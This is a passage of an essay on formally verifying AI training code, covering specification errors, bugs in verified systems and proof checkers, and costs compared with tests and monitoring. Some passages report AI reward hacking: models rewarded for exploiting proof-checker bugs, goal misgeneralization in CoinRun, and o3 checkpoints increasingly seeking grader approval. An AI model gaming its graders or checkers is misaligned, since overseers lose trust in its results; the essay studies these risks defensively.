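The theorem's trusted base includes everything the theorem assumes. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, gives a standard list: formal models of a system's components, components that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proofs. The trusted base also includes the specification, and the paper that reported the flipped reward has an error in its own specification.

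Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on labellers' choices among four texts. In simpler notation, their equation 1 gives the loss as

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}[\log p_b], \qquad p_b = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

where $r_0$ to $r_3$ are the reward model's scores for the four texts and $b$ is the number of the one that the labeller chose. The reward model gives that choice a probability of $p_b$, so the logarithm rises as the model gets better at predicting labellers. A loss should fall, and the formula needs a minus sign in front. The paper then says that the researchers trained the reward model with Adam on this loss, and Adam minimises.

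If the reward model gives all four texts the same score, the printed expression is −1.39. It rises to −0.11 if the model gives the chosen text a probability of 90%, and falls to −4.61 if the model gives that text 1%. Minimising the printed expression would therefore teach the reward model to prefer texts that people rejected. The expression also has no minimum, because it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

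The researchers' program evidently included the minus sign missing from the equation, since labellers liked the resulting models. Most readers will supply the sign without noticing. But if an engineer copied the equation into Lean as the specification, a verified toolchain would implement it as written, and code with the correct sign would fail the proof. Reinforcement learning would then favour text that labellers disliked, while a correct KL penalty kept it fluent. The result could be much like the explicit stories of 2019, even though the code matched its specification.

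One safeguard is to prove simple facts about the specification itself, such as that raising the chosen text's score should lower the loss. The printed formula's slope with respect to that score is 1 minus the chosen text's probability, or +0.75 in a four-way tie, so an attempt to prove that the slope is negative would fail. This safeguard works only if somebody thinks to state the fact.

### Labels, data and settings

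A trained reward model is a fixed function, so the theorem can include it in the written objective. A proof could also show that the program fitted the model correctly to the stored labels. But no formula defines what those labels should have been. In four-way comparisons of sentiment and summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers even less often.

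They also point out a weakness in using the same group of labellers to train and judge a model. A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those labellers, but not that their judgements reflect what the researchers care about. Some labellers may have treated copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, which would have rewarded the model for copying.

A training program can compute every update correctly from the wrong data. A loss mask marks which tokens the model learns from, and Wen and colleagues found that the mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop. If the specification treats the mask as given, every update could satisfy the theorem despite this error. Of the 61 problems the researchers found, 12 concerned tokens or masks that differed from the model's official release, and 11 of those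 were silent.

Developers can move some of this out of the trusted base by treating the official conversation format as a specification and comparing every training example with it, as Wen and colleagues do. Numerical settings are harder to check because they often have no official value. If somebody types 0.01 instead of 0.1 for the strength of the KL penalty, the theorem still holds, but for an objective whose penalty is a tenth as strong as intended. The certificate also has to name the exact version of every library, since 27 of the 61 problems came from software that the training frameworks depend on.

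### Bugs in verified systems

Other fields have more experience with verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers still found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

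They found no bugs in the verified protocols, despite looking for more than eight months. By contrast, four widely used systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. The comparison is rough because those systems are much larger and have many more users, but it suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts of the systems they covered.

A typical shim bug came from a false assumption about the network. One server was written as if a single read would always return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. A verified training program would have similar shims connecting it to its data loader, its kernels and the software that passes gradients between chips.

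One of the specification bugs concerned repeated requests. If a client sends "add 1" and the network delivers it twice, the server should add 1 only once. The server had code to ensure this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. The developers replied that they had not understood the guarantee to include this property. People could disagree in the same way about the direction of a KL divergence.

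The worst tool bug made any program pass, even one that asserted something false. When the prover crashed, the build tool read a line reporting no errors and stopped before the next line, which reported the crash. The released package included incompatible libraries that caused the prover to crash in this way.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing a specification by breaking the program on purpose and checking that the proof fails. In training code, an engineer could delete the KL penalty, flip the reward's sign or divide by the length of the answer, and rerun the proof after each change. If the proof still passes, it does not cover the part of the objective that was changed. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) recommends a related check, which looks for conditions in a specification that the verifier never reaches. It found specification bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

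Later evidence is similar, though less reassuring about the verified parts. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a missing mathematical step. A wrong constant in a training objective could go undetected in the same way.

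*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) puts CompCert's bug count many orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. Most of the bugs found were in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions and has no proof. The paper mainly recommends checking CompCert's model of those instructions against real processors.

### The proof checker and the machine

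Lean is part of the trusted base of several of the proofs about training. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent ran it more than 105 million times on unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the library's verified code. The agent found a crash in a file parser that nobody had verified, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

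A runtime bug can make a verified program misbehave, but a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, can make Lean accept a false theorem. Lean's developers fixed two such kernel bugs in July 2026. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug let malicious code get any statement accepted, but only where such code already had simpler ways to cheat.

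The other bug was more serious. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that it also affected comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. An independent checker, nanoda, had a different bug instead, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Using two checkers is therefore safer than using one, but it doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.

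Both kernel bugs required deliberately malicious code, so an engineer is unlikely to trigger them by accident. They matter more if AI systems write the proofs, because training that rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts would also reward it for exploiting a bug in the checker.

A complete certificate would still rely on the drivers, communication libraries and chips beneath the proof checker. George and colleagues assume that each GPU kernel matches its definition, including details such as memory layout and the order of additions. A driver update could make that assumption false without any change to the proof, so engineers would have to repeat their hardware tests after each update.

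### Correct updates and learned goals

Even if everything in the trusted base were correct, the theorem would describe only how the weights change during training, not what the trained network does with new inputs. Two networks that behave identically on every training input have the same loss, so the written objective ranks them equally, even though they may behave very differently on other inputs.

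*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but running to the end had earned the same points in training as getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that, with the same reward, placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

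Language models may learn to pursue the grader's approval in a similar way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each on invented documents that made opposite claims about what graders reward. Copies of later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly, even when the documents said that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The researchers point out that even if such a model were trained with a perfect grader, it could still go wrong when nothing is grading it.

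## Is proof worth its cost compared with tests and monitoring?

Until recently, machine-checked proof was too expensive for almost every software project. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, about 435 lines of C per person-year, one person would need more than two years to verify a 1,000-line file of loss functions. seL4's proof is about 23 times as long as its code, while Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the ratio at eight for the verified compiler CompCert.

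With AI, writing proofs takes much less human effort. In mid-2025, language models still struggled with CLEVER, a benchmark that asks for programs with Lean-checked proofs, according to *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*. In April 2026, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* described a 7,800-line proof, written by AI in about 96 hours, for a verified compiler. Category Labs, which verifies critical parts of the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks on one Rocq proof in 2025 and now expects AI agents to do more than 95% of such work, according to its *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*.

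Proofs about individual runs still take a lot of computation, because each run needs its own. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, generates cryptographic evidence that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary software running the same model.

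### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

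Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, reports that the theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. Each theorem rules out a crash for every input within its stated limits, whereas a fuzz test can try only some inputs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions that ordinary fuzzing would be unlikely to try.

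The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, with all their library code built in, running in a simplified model of Linux. They also cover only particular properties. For example, an image decoder that returned a black square for every file might never crash, and so might satisfy its theorem.

The project still took 180 million lines of proof, or about 1.5 million per library, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines. Nobody needs to read all those lines, because Rocq checks the proofs. Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to substantially reduce the cost of verifying critical components.

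These libraries have little in common with the code that computes a loss. Training programs run in parallel on thousands of accelerator chips, and much of their behaviour depends on Python and on chip makers' closed libraries. More importantly, a silent bug does not make the program crash, so the code with the flipped GPT-2 reward could have passed every memory-safety proof. The specification "must not crash" also works for almost any library, while each loss function needs its own formula. The part of a training pipeline most like these libraries is probably the software that decompresses files and decodes images before they reach the model.

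Proving things about the compiled programs, as Claude did in this project, would still be useful for training code, because the guarantees don't depend on the compiler being correct. Keles points out that this also avoids the need for a formal model of each programming language, although the model of the machine still has to be right.

### The case for proof

A theorem's main advantage is that it covers every input that meets its conditions. This matters most when failures occur only in cases that few people would test, such as when a compiler rule fails only for tables or a bug appears only when two settings are both on.

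Proofs can also protect code when someone refactors it, as long as the proof checker runs again after every change. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that much of the work on a mature program is meant to preserve what existing code does. The old code can then serve as the specification for the new code. Theorem's prototype takes a Rocq program and generates a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy.

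The refactor that flipped the GPT-2 reward was a change of this kind. The obvious theorem to prove is that the new code returns the same reward as the old code for every prompt and answer. Nobody would have had to define a cheerful story or derive the right KL penalty to state it. The proof would have failed at the flipped sign, but comparing the two versions on a single answer would almost certainly have shown the difference too.

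Another argument for proof is that AI systems now write much of the code, faster than people can review it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and thinks proof writing suits language models because mistakes do little harm. If the model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Tests are a less independent check, because an AI system that misunderstands an objective can write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong answer. It could make the same mistake in a specification, but a person is more likely to notice it in one line of mathematics than in a thousand lines of code.

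Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, predicted that AI theorem proving would make provably safe systems increasingly routine to build. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that once AI systems are risky or capable enough, their developers should have to demonstrate safety to standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Both papers aim at much more than correct software, but it seems reasonable for a developer who needs strong evidence about a whole AI system to start by showing that its training code does what the developer says.

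Even an unfinished proof can be worth the effort for the bugs it uncovers. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software toolkit in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Category Labs reports that its verification work found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

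### The case against

Training code changes constantly. *Formal verification goes mainstream 2026* notes that a small change to a program can break its proof and require extensive rework, which used to make proof impractical for code that changes daily. AI can now do much of that rework. But in research, the written objective often changes along with the code, so the specification has to change too. A team that tries five versions of a KL penalty in a week needs five specifications, most of them for versions it will drop by the following week.

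Verification also requires correct specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that start-ups hoping to use AI to verify software in hours or days first need a formal description of what each program should do.

A program can be proved to meet a specification that rules out very few errors. The round-trip theorem that Lean (2026) presents for a verified compression library would, alone, also hold if the compressor and decompressor left the data unchanged. A training team could likewise prove too little by showing only that the KL penalty is zero when the trained model matches the original. The correct penalty has this property, but so do the penalty with its sign flipped, all three sampled estimators, and a program with no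 penalty.

Readers once had some protection against empty theorems, because researchers who spent years on a proof had their reputations at stake, and other experts reviewed and built on the result. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than such experts can review. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of using that phrase. A bug report is easier to trust because anyone can run the failing example.

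The specification can also differ from the program in use. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and its developers don't promise that the three agree, so a person has to compare them. In a training project where the code changes daily, the Lean version could easily fall behind.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives an example of how little verified software can guarantee about a larger system. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not make it fail. One analysis attributed only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect code would have left about 80% of the risk. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. He still favours verifying the code of powerful AI systems,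 and mainly criticises the hope for guarantees about the physical world, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful.

One critic replied that Dickson had attacked broader claims than the proposals make, since they include narrow guarantees, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. Omohundro answered that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. The disagreement is mostly about biology, physics and human behaviour, so it has little bearing on a loss function, which is already a mathematical object. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

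The objection with the most force for training code is that simple checks would have caught most of the known bugs.

### Bugs and remedies

For each bug, the table lists the test, type, proof and monitor that would probably have caught it with the least effort. A dash means no practical remedy of that kind is available.

| Bug | Test | Type | Proof | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped reward in GPT-2 | Compare old and new code on one answer | Separate types for rewards and costs, if the sign changed after labelling | New reward equals old reward | How often people prefer the trained model to the original |
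| Naive average over mini-batches | Split one batch of unequal texts in two ways | – | Loss equals total loss divided by total tokens | – |
| PPO code that divides by answer length | Compare the update with the formula for two lengths | – | Update matches PPO's formula | Length of wrong answers |
| $k_1$ differentiated in the loss | Compute the exact gradient with two possible answers | – | Average update equals the gradient of the KL divergence | – |
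| Reasoning visible to reward code | Read the reward code's inputs in every environment | Reward function that accepts only a task and an answer | Noninterference | Automated search of the graders' inputs |
| Training on misbehaviour as well as confessions | Print the token weights for one conversation | – | Misbehaviour always has a weight of 0 | Rate of misbehaviour compared with an earlier model |
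| Diverging copies in BLOOM-176B | Compare copies after a short run on two chips | – | Split update equals single-machine update, including the optimiser | Compare copies during the run |
| Biased rounding in FlashAttention | Average the error against FP32, on data from the run | – | – | Growth of the weights |
| Mismatch between sampler and trainer | Compute one answer's probability in both programs | – | – | The same comparison during the run |
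| Outdated counter in a compiled PyTorch model | Call the compiled and uncompiled versions several times | – | Compiler preserves the program; no such proof exists for PyTorch | – |
| Defective chip | Factory-style tests, which miss most defects | – | – | Repeat some steps on another chip |

A test that runs in minutes would probably have caught nine of the eleven bugs. The exceptions are the defective chip and the rounding bias, which depended on the weights and data that the run had reached. Redwood Research guessed that a few person-hours of reading would have exposed the larger reasoning leaks. Given these cases, a team with no tests of its reward code should write some before it considers a proof.

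However, each test in the table looks obvious because the bug is now known. Engineers at several organisations could have split a batch two ways or printed a few token weights, but nobody did so in time.

An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to know what to look for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a benchmark of 21 logic bugs (violations of a rule the software should follow) from a database and several compression and image libraries. Claude Mythos 5 looked for each bug by four methods, first with only the source code and then with the violated rule as well.

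| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

The fourth method used symbolic execution, which tracks a program's possible paths with symbols instead of numbers. It found no bugs without the rule, and when the model had the rule and found 13 by reading the code, the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them.

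The choice between review and informal proof mattered much less than whether the model had the rule. This supports the sceptics' view that most of the work is writing the specification, and that an easier method can then do nearly as well as proof. But no proof assistant checked the informal proofs, and the task was to find a known bug, not to establish that none remained. A reviewer who finds 20 of 21 bugs can't tell from the code that one remains. A machine-checked proof would settle whether any did, at least for the rule in question.

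Models are also getting better at review without a stated rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs this way, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

AI can propose the rules too. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers general properties code should have, then generates many inputs to look for violations. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are widely used Python libraries for numerical work. For training code, such an agent could check thousands of random batches for gradients that change with how the batch is split. This testing gives weaker assurance than a proof,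 but it can start the same day and covers the arithmetic the chip performs.

Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to specify, as happened with the bug in Anthropic's confession data. But by the time it does, the developers have already paid for the faulty training.

### Where to spend the effort

Proof makes the most sense for code that many runs share, such as a library. In an invented example, a loss function has a 1% chance of containing a bug that its tests have missed, the bug would waste $50,000 per run, and a proof costs $5,000. If only one run uses the function, the proof saves $500 on average, a tenth of its cost. If 100 runs use it, the average saving rises to $50,000.

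Loss functions, gradient rules and compiler rewrites are good candidates for proof. They are small and change slowly, and a person can read the whole specification. The specification "total loss divided by total tokens" fits on one line, and many teams relied on the faulty implementation in Transformers. Rewrite rules take even less work to verify, because the two sides of each rule are the specification, and TensorRight can prove most of XLA's rules automatically. For security software, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly treats widely used codebases of fewer than 200,000 lines as the lower-risk investment.

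Plans for splitting a model across machines are much larger, but they are still worth verifying. They too come with a specification, the single-machine model, and TrainVerify's checks take hours, while a training run can take months. Noninterference is also worth enforcing, because one short rule covers every training environment and a type can enforce most of it.

Proof adds least where the objective is still changing or where there is no formula for the right answer, as with language-model graders. Keles makes a similar distinction in ordinary software between databases and user interfaces, since databases have a much clearer standard of correctness. Engineers also still need measurement to detect rounding bias and defective chips.

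A team can start with tests and add proofs later. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model can serve as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests (which check that a change hasn't broken anything) before anybody proves the program correct. Developers could write the loss in Lean while still experimenting, compare the training code with it on random batches, and attempt the proof once the formula has stopped changing.
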